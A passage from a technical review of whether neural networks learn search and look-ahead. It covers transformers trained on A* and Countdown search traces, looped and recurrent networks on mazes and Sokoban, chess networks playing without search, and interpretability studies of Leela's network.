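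Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, trained transformers to write out this process. Their training text has a "create" entry when A* discovers a square and a "close" entry when A* explores it. This is the trace for a 3-by-3 maze:

| Entry | Square | Steps from start | Estimated steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| create, then close | (0,2), the start | 0 | 3 |
| create, then close | (0,1) | 1 | 2 |
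| create | (0,0) | 2 | 1 |
| create | (1,1) | 2 | 1 |
| close | (0,0) | 2 | 1 |
| create, then close | (1,0), the goal | 3 | 0 |

Squares (0,0) and (1,1) both have a total of 3. A* happens to explore (0,0) first, finds the goal next to it and never explores (1,1). The text then ends with the path.

For comparison, Lehnert and colleagues trained other models to write only the path. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, even the smallest model trained on traces did better than much larger path-only models. For more than 90% of the test mazes, the models trained on traces reproduced the entire A* trace, thousands of tokens long, without error.

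The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The test used 200 new puzzles with two boxes on a 7-by-7 grid, and each model had 64 attempts at each puzzle.

| Training text | Parameters | Solved | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
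| Trace and solution | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Trace and solution, shortened three times | 45 million | 95.5% | 93.7% |
| Solution only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Trace and solution | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solution only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Models that didn't write out a search still solved over 90% of these puzzles. Writing out the search mainly helped smaller models, and it helped models find the shortest solution rather than any solution.

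To produce the shortened traces, Lehnert and colleagues had the small model write 32 traces for each training puzzle. If the shortest one that led to an optimal solution was shorter than the original, it replaced the original in the next round of training. After three rounds, the final model, called Searchformer, wrote traces that were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*, the algorithm it first imitated, on the puzzles it solved optimally. Searchformer used fewer search steps than A* but didn't save computation, because every token in a trace takes a forward pass, while A* needs only a few simple operations per square.

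The test puzzles came from the same settings as the training puzzles, so these results don't show whether the learned search works on larger puzzles. Trace length would be one obstacle, since some Sokoban traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens and the researchers left out any longer than 10,000 because of memory limits.

### Learning from searches that fail

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model on less efficient searches. Their task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They generated 500,000 search traces using twelve simple strategies, some breadth-first and some depth-first. Only about 57% reached the target.

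In one example, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. The trace first lists five possible operations, including 74 − 44 = 30. It then moves to the branch where 24, 36 and 30 remain, and tries 36 − 24 = 12. This leaves 30 and 12, whose difference is the target. But the search is breadth-first, so it goes through the other four branches before continuing this one. The text records each position, each operation tried and each move to another branch. It doesn't include the estimates that the search program used to choose between branches, so the model has to learn to make its own.

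A second model was trained only on correct solutions, such as 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. Both models had 250 million parameters and were trained for the same number of steps. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems. The second model solved 25.73%, although its training data contained far more correct solutions.

The second model also wrote intermediate steps, so it didn't answer in a single pass. It did worse because it had to choose the first operation without trying any, and its training included no examples of going back after a bad choice. The gain therefore comes from writing out a search, including its mistakes, and not just from writing intermediate steps.

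The search model solved slightly fewer problems than the programs it imitated. Its task was harder because it had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further, either on its own correct traces or by reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness and brevity. Accuracy rose by about five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of training problems on which the original trace had failed. This doesn't prove that they had found better methods, because each original trace used only one of the twelve strategies and another might have succeeded. But they also solved about 4% of the problems that all twelve strategies failed on, which is stronger evidence.

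The experiment didn't test larger problems. With five numbers instead of four, a trace can run to 60,000 tokens, but the model's context held 4,096. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) points out that the context limit also affected the training data. To keep traces short enough, the search programs had to skip many branches, so they missed some solutions.

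### Search inside and outside a board-game model

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) applied written search to chess and compared it with search by an outside program. Its model is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, trained entirely on text records of board games, including 3.1 billion chess positions with Stockfish's evaluations. Given a position, the model outputs a list of legal moves, each with an estimated chance of winning, followed by the best move. It can also write out the board that results from a move.

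In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model for each new position. The model returns the new board, the legal moves and their values. The program stores the tree and chooses which line to examine next, so each call handles only one position. The program can also run several calls at once and discard badly formatted replies. AlphaZero divides the work the same way, except that its network doesn't have to work out the rules.

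In internal search, the model does all of this in its own text. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each position and how many plies to look ahead. The model evaluates the position, writes out the boards after its preferred moves, evaluates those, uses minimax to carry the values back to the root and chooses a move. Schultz and colleagues describe this as a single model call, but it takes one forward pass for each token.

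To teach the model internal search, the researchers built trees up to three plies deep from Stockfish's evaluations and converted them to text. They then continued training on a mixture of 40% search traces and 60% of the original kind of data.

In one trace, the model is told to consider three moves and look one ply further. It first gives its highest value to a move to d6. It then writes out the positions after its three best moves and evaluates them again. This written search corrects the initial error by giving the highest value to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

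For external search, strength increased steadily with the number of simulations:

| Simulations per move | Estimated Elo | Average time per move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | not given |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 seconds |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 seconds |

These ratings are tied to a rating list for fast games, but the model took twelve minutes a move, too slow for such games, so the differences between rows are more meaningful than the ratings themselves. External search with 100 simulations also raised the model's rating by 244 points in Connect Four and 171 in Hex.

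Internal search also made the model stronger at chess, and larger trees helped more. The model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. The largest trees in the playing tests included four moves at each position and were two plies deep, so they had at most 16 end positions. A full two-ply search has 1,225 end positions, so the internal search relies heavily on the model's first judgement to pick the right moves.

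The model learned internal search by imitation. It doesn't fully meet Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition of search, because the prompt fixes the size of the tree in advance, regardless of what the model finds. Searchformer and the Countdown model come closer, since they stop when they reach the goal. All the trees in the playing tests were within the range of sizes used in training, so it is unknown whether the model could search deeper than its training examples. The model did cope with new positions, as almost none of the positions it played between moves 20 and 50 had appeared in its training data.

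### Running the same layers for longer

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a network can learn a method on small problems and then solve larger ones by applying it for longer. The networks are convolutional, not transformers, so in each layer a square receives information only from nearby squares. A block of four layers repeats with the same weights each time. The networks are trained on problems and correct answers, with no intermediate steps.

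A network trained on 9-by-9 mazes with 20 repetitions of the same layers solved about half of a set of 13-by-13 mazes. With five more repetitions, it solved over 70%. Networks with the same number of layers but separate weights for each layer did worse on the larger mazes. At 44 layers, for example, they solved 22.5%, while networks with repeated layers solved 29.7%. Reusing the same weights seems to push training towards steps that are useful at any stage.

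For chess, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 600,000 Lichess puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested them on harder ones. The networks had to mark the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. Repeating the layers more times improved accuracy on the harder puzzles, but the researchers call the gains modest.

In one puzzle, the network's confidence was at first equal across the board. By the 15th repetition, the network favoured several squares for a rook and a check by the queen, and it later settled on a rook move. It may have been comparing alternatives, or it may have been slowly recognising one familiar pattern. The researchers also warn that a puzzle's rating, which depends on how well people do on it, may not reflect how much computation it needs.

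When these networks ran for much longer than in training, they often lost a correct answer they had already found. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. The network receives the original problem again at every repetition, so the problem is always available. Training also sometimes starts from the partial result of a random number of repetitions, which stops the network from learning steps that work only at a particular repetition, such as the fifth.

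| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity (the parity of the bits so far) | 32 bits | 512 bits | 97% |
| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 59 × 59 | 97% |
| Mazes | 9 × 9 | 201 × 201 | 74% |

Most of the errors on the largest of these mazes consisted of a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show a solved 801 by 801 maze, which took 20,000 repetitions, or about 100,000 sequential layers.

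In another test, they inserted the internal values that a network had computed for one maze into the same network while it was working on a second maze. The network recovered and solved the second maze. It had evidently learned steps that move towards the solution from almost any state, which is why it could keep running for so long.

The two changes improved accuracy by only 4% on chess puzzles slightly harder than those in training. The extra repetitions no longer did harm, but they produced far less progress than on mazes. One likely reason is that a larger maze needs more of the same steps, whereas a harder chess puzzle on the same 64 squares may need a different idea.

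### What the maze networks learned

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) retested one of Bansal and colleagues' networks. With 3,000 repetitions, the network solved every test maze up to 99 by 99 that resembled its training mazes. The training mazes all had exactly one route between any two squares, and the start was always a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also fell quickly when mazes contained loops, and more repetitions did not help.

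The errors suggest that the network had learned something close to dead-end filling. This method blocks every square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal, and repeats until no such squares remain. This leaves the correct path and any loops in the maze, and the network's answers often included those loops. Across about 143,000 mazes, the network's output matched dead-end filling 98.8% of the time. Unlike the network, dead-end filling would have no trouble with a start that has several neighbours.

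The network learned dead-end filling, or something like it, without being shown the algorithm. But it can block each square by looking only at its neighbours, without comparing routes, so this isn't search. Chess has no obvious rule of this kind for removing bad moves. Success on huge mazes is therefore good evidence that repeated layers can carry out long computations, but only weak evidence that they would learn to search a game tree.

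Knutson and colleagues found that adding even a few mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved accuracy on such mazes but didn't make the networks better at larger ones. They also found that a network's internal values sometimes kept alternating between two states after it had found the correct path, so a program that ran until the values stopped changing would never stop in those cases.

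### Extra steps before a Sokoban move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network with repeated layers to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The network kept a memory from one move to the next and ran its layers several times before each move. It received rewards for playing well, but no search traces and no program for predicting the results of its moves. A trained network solved more levels when the researchers made it compute for a few extra steps before its first move.

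In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network sometimes walks in circles before starting a difficult level, which gives it more time to compute. They could predict its future moves from its internal values, and changing those values changed what it did next. The original network accepts only 10-by-10 levels, but after they modified it to take larger inputs, it solved some levels very different from those in its training.

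*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines how these plans form. The network represents predicted routes for the boxes and extends them over successive repetitions, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route turns out to be bad, the network can replace it. These plans appeared during training at about the same time as the benefit from extra steps.

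Of the networks with repeated layers, this one gives the best evidence of search learned end to end. It learned to form plans, revise them and use them to choose moves without being shown how. Sokoban is closer to chess than a maze is, because a mistake can be permanent, but like the graph tasks it has no opponent. Boxes also move only one square at a time, which suits a network that passes information between neighbouring squares.

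### Looped language models and unwritten thoughts

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. The model repeats a block of layers before it predicts each token and, like Bansal and colleagues' networks, receives the input again at each repetition. Training varied the number of repetitions at random, so users can choose how many to run. More repetitions improved results on reasoning tests, and harder tasks benefited from more repetitions than easier ones did.

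The model learned from ordinary text with no search traces, so it learned end to end whatever it does during the repetitions, which may not be search. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked inside the same model for signs of step-by-step reasoning on arithmetic problems and found little evidence of it. More repetitions helped only slightly on these problems, and the model did much better when it wrote out its steps.

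The looped models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) are smaller, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, but were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to better use of stored facts, since looping didn't increase how many facts a model could store. The models were trained with four repetitions and did worse with more, so unlike the maze networks, they hadn't learned a step they could repeat indefinitely.

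A model can also feed an intermediate result back to its first layer without writing it as a token. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), a model based on GPT-2 uses the vector from its last layer directly as the next input. Unlike a token, which has to name one step, this vector can represent several possible next steps at once.

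This helped on a task that required finding a path through a small graph of logical statements. The model with unwritten steps answered 97.0% correctly, compared with 77.5% for one that wrote out its reasoning and 76.7% for one that answered directly. Judging from its internal values, it seemed to keep several branches open and gradually drop the bad ones, much like a breadth-first search. But on school mathematics problems, the model that wrote out its reasoning did better, with 42.9% correct compared with 34.1% for the model with unwritten steps.

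The model learned this search only partly end to end. Training began with written solutions and replaced their steps with vectors a few at a time, and the model did much worse without these stages. But the written solutions contained only the correct path, so the model did not learn to keep several branches open by copying examples.

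## How well chess networks play without search

Real games provide a different kind of evidence from mazes and graphs. They show how well a network does on a problem known to be hard when it uses only one forward pass, or one per legal move. Ruoss and colleagues published their study in February 2024 as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, and later gave it the more modest title used above. Goldberg (2024) wrote that all previous computer systems that played at that level had used search. He called the result "crazy and interesting", but found it less so after a closer reading.

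### DeepMind's network

The 10 million games yielded about 530 million different positions. The network learned to predict Stockfish scores, which estimate the player's chance of winning. It takes as input the board, written as 77 characters, and one token for the move, and it outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of winning chance. The program plays the legal move with the highest average winning chance under those probabilities.

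Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament in which each pair of players played 400 games. They also tested the players on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the player found every move of the solution.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2007 | 85.5% |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2224 | 92.1% |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2299 | 93.5% |
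| AlphaZero's policy, one pass | 1620 | 61.0% |
| AlphaZero's value, one pass per legal move | 1853 | 82.1% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | 2502 | 95.8% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2706 | 99.1% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network could not have remembered the answers.

The largest network reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans in 174 blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes. In a separate run of 228 games, nearly all against other programs, it reached 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while many programs play on. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs also exploit tactical mistakes that humans miss.

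Chess masters who reviewed the games found that in most of the network's losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, the network captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop. White pushed a pawn to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat, and took the bishop a move later.

### Layers and size

If a transformer spread the steps of a search over its layers, extra layers should help it search further. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on a million games. They kept the number of parameters constant, so the deeper networks had narrower layers.

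| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.3% | 54.4% |
| 4 | 76.2% | 59.9% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 62.3% |
| 16 | 80.4% | 62.3% |

The first version of the paper concluded that the benefit of extra layers levels off at around eight layers, while the revised version says about 16. The last two rows differ by nine puzzles out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The narrower vectors may also have offset some of the benefit of extra layers.

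The comparison between the larger networks is also inconclusive. The 270-million-parameter network is 75 points stronger than the 136-million one and has 16 layers instead of eight, with vectors of the same length, but it also has twice as many parameters. The step from 9 million to 136 million parameters kept eight layers, made the vectors four times as long and added 217 points, so width and the number of parameters account for much of the improvement.

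More data helped too. Networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit when trained on only 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000. Better labels made no clear difference to small networks. They solved 83.3% of puzzles when Stockfish spent half a second scoring each move in their training data, and 84.0% when it spent a twentieth of a second.

### Objections and replies

Critics questioned the words "without search" because the program tries every legal move. Ruoss and colleagues don't claim that a player is searchless if it evaluates the board that each legal move would produce. But their main network receives only the current board and the name of a move, so it has to compute the move's consequences itself.

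Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to name Stockfish's best move in a single pass. It was 492 points weaker than the main design when both learned from the same games, and 252 points weaker when both had the same number of training examples. They suspected the labels were the problem, because each label gives the best move but no information about the others. Later networks support this explanation. Leela's policy, which learns from the full distribution of visits in a search, loses much less strength by playing in one pass.

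Another objection, which is correct, is that the knowledge comes from an engine that searches. Ruoss and colleagues present the work as a test of whether a network can approximate such an engine. Leela's networks also depend on search, since the strongest of them learned from games played by a program that examined about 600 positions per move.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026) tried to improve that Leela network without search. They had it play against itself, choosing each move in one pass, and rewarded it for good results. The best version gained about 17 Elo points, though they warn that part of the gain may come from picking the best of many runs. So far, learning without search has added little to what the network had already learned from search.

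DeepMind's network also needed help to finish won games. Stockfish labeled any forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three and a mate in five looked equally good. Because the network had no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch from one winning plan to another and end up drawing. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the program asked Stockfish to choose among them. The network also couldn't detect repetition from the board alone, so the program treated a move as a draw if it would repeat a position for the third time. These rules don't explain how the network reached winning positions, but they helped it win them, so the ratings measure the network together with these aids.

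The claim of grandmaster strength is based on blitz games. Miłosz and colleagues note that ratings on chess websites are well above those from in-person tournaments, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, where games last hours. More time lets a human calculate further but doesn't help a network that makes one pass per move.

In reply to sceptics, one of the DeepMind researchers said the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only two of 365 games. These results are good evidence of strong blitz play, but not of equal strength in slow games. The paper acknowledges that the network has no rating from official tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that Leela's BT4 network won all five games against a human rated above 2100. If draws are ignored, a player only 200 points stronger than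 that opponent would win all five games about a quarter of the time.

### Leela's networks

The Leela team responded within the month. In Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), BT4 solved more hard puzzles with one pass per position than DeepMind's largest network did with one pass per legal move.

Matches later confirmed the difference. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, measured 2347 Elo for a similar network that played in one pass. The 2026 Chessformer study by Monroe and colleagues gives these results, on a scale that again fixes DeepMind's largest network at 2299:

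| Network | Way of playing | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela transformer (BT4), 191 million parameters | One pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| The same | One pass per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Leela convolutional network, 195 million | One pass | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| The same | One pass per legal move | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
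| DeepMind transformer, 270 million | One pass per legal move | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

This largely answers the objection about trying every move. A single pass through BT4 plays better than about 20 passes through DeepMind's network and uses about 1/56 of the computation. Trying every move adds only 92 rating points.

The gain came partly from a better fit to the board. It did not come from more layers, since BT4 has 15 and DeepMind's network has 16. DeepMind's network reads the squares as a line of text, in which opposite corners are as far apart as possible, although a bishop can move between them in one turn. In BT4, the state of the board adjusts how strongly each square attends to every other square. In small test networks, this added 83 Elo points compared with the simplest way of encoding the squares' positions.

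The convolutional network, with a depth of 40, is still 278 points weaker than BT4 when both play in one pass. Convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring squares, and Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that the project's own often missed ideas involving distant pieces. Extra layers evidently improve play less when a network needs several of them just to connect a rook with its target.

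### The same network with search

Adding search makes networks that play in one pass much stronger. These ratings come from different pools, so only the gain within each row is meaningful.

| Network | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1620 | 2502 with 400 simulations | 882 |
| Network trained on limited hardware | 1658 | 3251 with 100,000 searches | 1,593 |

The second row is from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). The last tenfold increase in search, from 10,000 to 100,000, added only 137 points, while the earlier tenfold increases added an average of about 364. Schultz and colleagues' model gained only 286 points from 2,000 simulations. It may have had less to gain than AlphaZero because it was already much stronger without search, but this is uncertain because the ratings come from different pools.

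Full engines remain far ahead of networks that play without search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a computer rating list from April 2026 rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela with search at 3444. This list uses yet another rating pool.

### Exchanging training for search

Training and search can partly replace each other. In 2021, Andy Jones measured this trade-off in AlphaZero-style programs that played the board game Hex. With ten times as much computation in training, a program could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth as much computation during play, until there was no search left to cut. A developer whose program will play many games may therefore do better to add training, which is done once, than to add search at every move.

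Chess shows a similar trade-off, though less cleanly. BT4 in one pass comes within 130 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. By Monroe and Chalmers' figures, one evaluation by AlphaZero's network takes 1.77 billion operations, so 400 take about 708 billion, or 93 times as many as BT4 uses for its move. BT4 has seven times as many parameters as AlphaZero's network, a better design and different training, so training alone does not account for the reduction in computation.

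Search can also partly make up for a weaker network. BT4's lead over the convolutional network shrank from 278 points to between 105 and 112 when Monroe and colleagues put both into the full Leela engine. In 2,000-game matches at three time limits, the longest four times the shortest, the lead hardly changed. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also describes a much smaller network trained to imitate the main one. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached 2873, well below the roughly 3114 that the main network reached with 10,000.

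### Hard positions

Elo averages over whole games, so an exchange that works on average could still fail in the positions that need the most calculation. Forced mates allow a more direct test, because their length is known. Miłosz and colleagues gave BT4 up to 20,000 puzzles of each length and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move preserved the forced mate.

| Mate in | Plies to mate | Puzzles solved | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
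|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 98.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 92.6% | 94% |
| 4 | 7 | 77.2% | 83% |
| 5 | 9 | 58.0% | 75% |

Longer puzzles have more moves to get wrong, which exaggerates the decline in the third column. The last column roughly corrects for this. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so dividing the accuracy on mates in five (58.0%) by the accuracy on mates in four (77.2%) gives the accuracy on that first move, if the new position is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four.

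Accuracy on the first move falls steadily, whereas Ye and colleagues saw graph networks fail suddenly beyond a certain distance. The layers could still set a limit, because the number of moves in a mate is a poor measure of the steps a network would need. Some long mates consist of checks with only one legal reply, while shorter ones can branch widely.

At least some of the failures come from training, since the same 15 layers solved 81.4% of the mates in four after self-play. In 71% of the general puzzles that the original network got wrong, the right move had been its second choice. Self-play mostly moved such near misses into first place, and it fixed no puzzle where the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%. A small external search would correct many of the same mistakes, since it would only have to compare the top two moves.

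Training directly on puzzles improved puzzle accuracy more but weakened the rest of the network's play. Accuracy on puzzles rated 2400 or higher rose from 60.0% to 68.0%, while playing strength fell by 258 points. In 1,000 games against the original, the puzzle-trained version won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. More training can therefore improve results on hard tactics without replacing search in actual games. A program that searches can spend its effort on the current position without changing how it judges others.

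Some hard positions favour the network instead. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Leela had built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side cannot break. In one pass, Monroe and Chalmers' network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw as the most likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still scored the position as an easy win for itself. Looking a few plies further does not help, because a fortress holds however long the game lasts. A learned pattern can therefore replace an enormous search in some positions, but a long forced line with no familiar pattern still has to be calculated.

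### What the moves reveal about the method

A high rating could come from either amortised evaluation or look-ahead, but mistakes can be more informative than good moves. Checking even a few replies to the bishop's capture on h3 would have revealed the pawn move that trapped it. In another game, DeepMind's network gave up a rook for a knight and evaluated its own position as better. One move later, its evaluation reversed and agreed with Stockfish's. A proper search of the line should have anticipated the later evaluation. These cases show that the network does not reliably search even two plies, though it might do so in other positions.

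Chess networks also play worse when familiar patterns are missing. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order but move almost exactly as usual. DeepMind's smallest network was rated 2054 against programs in ordinary chess, but only 1539 in Fischer random. The drop suggests that the network relies heavily on positions being similar to those in its training. But a program that searched with a learned evaluation would also play worse, because its evaluation would be less accurate on unfamiliar boards.

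Even play that looks far-sighted may not come from looking ahead. Monroe and Chalmers' network finds every move of a famous attack in which the grandmaster Nigel Short walked his king up a crowded board to help give mate. The network chose each move afresh from the current position, so it may have calculated the mate from the start, or it may only have rated a one-square king advance as the best move four times in a row.

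## What has been found inside chess networks

A chess network's rating and mistakes fit several explanations of how it chooses a move. To narrow these down, researchers have recorded the values inside Leela's network while it computes, changed some of them and checked whether the chosen move changes. The network keeps a separate vector for each square, so they can examine what it stores at h4 and at g6 separately.

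### Probing, patching and ablation

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as a later move, from a network's internal values. If the probe works on new positions, the values contain that information in an easily extracted form. But the network may not use the information, and a probe can sometimes compute the answer itself. To check for the second problem, researchers train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights, which receives the board but has learned nothing about chess.

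Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information it stores. Researchers run the network on two boards that differ in one detail, chosen so that the best move on the original board is bad on the altered one. They then run the original board again, but replace the vector at one square and one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered board, and let the later layers run as usual. If the network now gives the right move a lower probability, the original vector held information that the choice depended on. Patching can only detect information that differs between the two boards, so what it can find depends on how the researchers alter the board.

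Ablation removes part of the network, for example by setting a single attention weight to zero. This can show how information travels between squares. But a network may play worse after any disturbance, so researchers compare the effect with that of similar changes elsewhere in the network.

Effects are usually measured in log odds, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. A fall of 1.5 takes a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

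Patching and ablation can show that the network uses information about a later move, but not how it obtained that information. It might have worked through the moves one by one or recognised a familiar arrangement of pieces. Much of the dispute about Leela is over which of these explanations is correct.

### Selecting the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions are at least three plies long. To exclude puzzles that could be solved by recognizing simple patterns, they used a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters and dropped every puzzle in which it gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. They also required Leela's network to give each of the solver's moves at least 50%, because they needed to know which line to look for inside it. Finally, they required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, to ensure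 that the reply was obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set.

This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver offers a piece and the opponent takes it.

The weak network also helped choose the altered boards. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move below 10% but barely changed how the weak network rated that move. From these, it picked the change that affected the weak network least. The altered detail therefore tends to matter for a reason that simple pattern matching would miss.

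### One puzzle, layer by layer

In the puzzle where the knight moves to g6, Black's king is on h8 and White's queen stops it from moving to g8. The knight gives check, and the pawn on h7 has to take it, which opens the h-file. White's rook then checkmates by moving from d4 to h4. On the altered board, a piece on h6 blocks the rook's path to the king.

Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time and found that the most important square changed from layer to layer.

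| Layers | Square with the largest effect | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The square where the two boards differ |
| Middle | h4 | Where the rook lands on the third ply |
| Late | g6 | Where the knight lands on the first ply |

The effects at h6 and g6 are unsurprising. The two boards differ only at h6 at first, and at the end the network scores each move using only the vectors of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. But nothing in the network's design makes h4 important to a knight move from another square to g6.

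The pattern also held on average. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third ply lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to take it from 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares not listed in the table, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%. This is a demanding comparison, because the most influential square was chosen separately for each puzzle.

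The opponent's replies showed no similar effect, even when they landed on a separate square. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. It may be because the replies in these puzzles are obvious, or because hiding the opponent's best reply would not make the solver's move look any worse.

### How a later move affects the first one

Each layer of the network has 24 attention heads, separate sets of attention weights that work in parallel. When the researchers patched the output of one head at a time, a head in layer 12 had by far the largest average effect. In the example, this head moves information from h4 into the vector at g6, so the rook's later move can influence the score of the knight's move.

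A head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the weight linking these two landing squares was the largest in this head. Setting that one weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once. In most puzzles, though, the effect was smaller than 1.5, so the network must often use other routes or not need this information.

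Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third ply was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except back to the square it came from. They tested only puzzles whose solutions continued beyond the third ply, so that the move had further consequences to work out. In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to work out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

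The researchers also trained a probe to find the destination square of the third ply, given the destination square of the first. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights. Accuracy could be this high only because they had selected puzzles with a forced line that the network solves.

### How general the effects are

Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that the effects are often large where they occur, but that some of the selected puzzles show almost none. Jenner would not have trusted the probe on its own. Removing the information that the probe relies on often made the network play worse, but so did random changes of similar size. The team also had no experiment in which inserting a different future move made the network prepare for that move instead, which would have been stronger evidence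 than worse play alone.

The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the solver's first move. In those puzzles, the single weight in the layer-12 head mattered less than the other 4,095 together, so this head may mainly handle sacrifices that the opponent accepts. Discussing the work online, Jenner added that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions. Much of the network's strength comes from good decisions in such ordinary positions.

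Jenner and colleagues claim that the network looks ahead, but not that it searches. Each of their puzzles has one best line, and they did not test whether the network compares that line with others. A network could instead examine one promising line and, if that fails, play a move that looks safe.

The team briefly tried a comparison that they never published, but Jenner described it to Filan. They used positions where either of two first moves starts a mating sequence. Interfering with one of these moves left the network's evaluation high, while interfering with both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. Minimax would produce this result, since White needs only one winning move. But the team tested only a few such puzzles and found no easy way to collect more.

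### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found that the effect of a later move depends on where the pieces land. In this table, the digits stand for the landing squares in order of play, and a repeated digit means a piece lands on the same square as an earlier move.

| Landing squares | Last three plies | Effect of patching the fifth ply's square |
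|---|---|---|
| 1 1 2 2 3 | The opponent takes the piece that just moved, and the solver then moves elsewhere | Strong |
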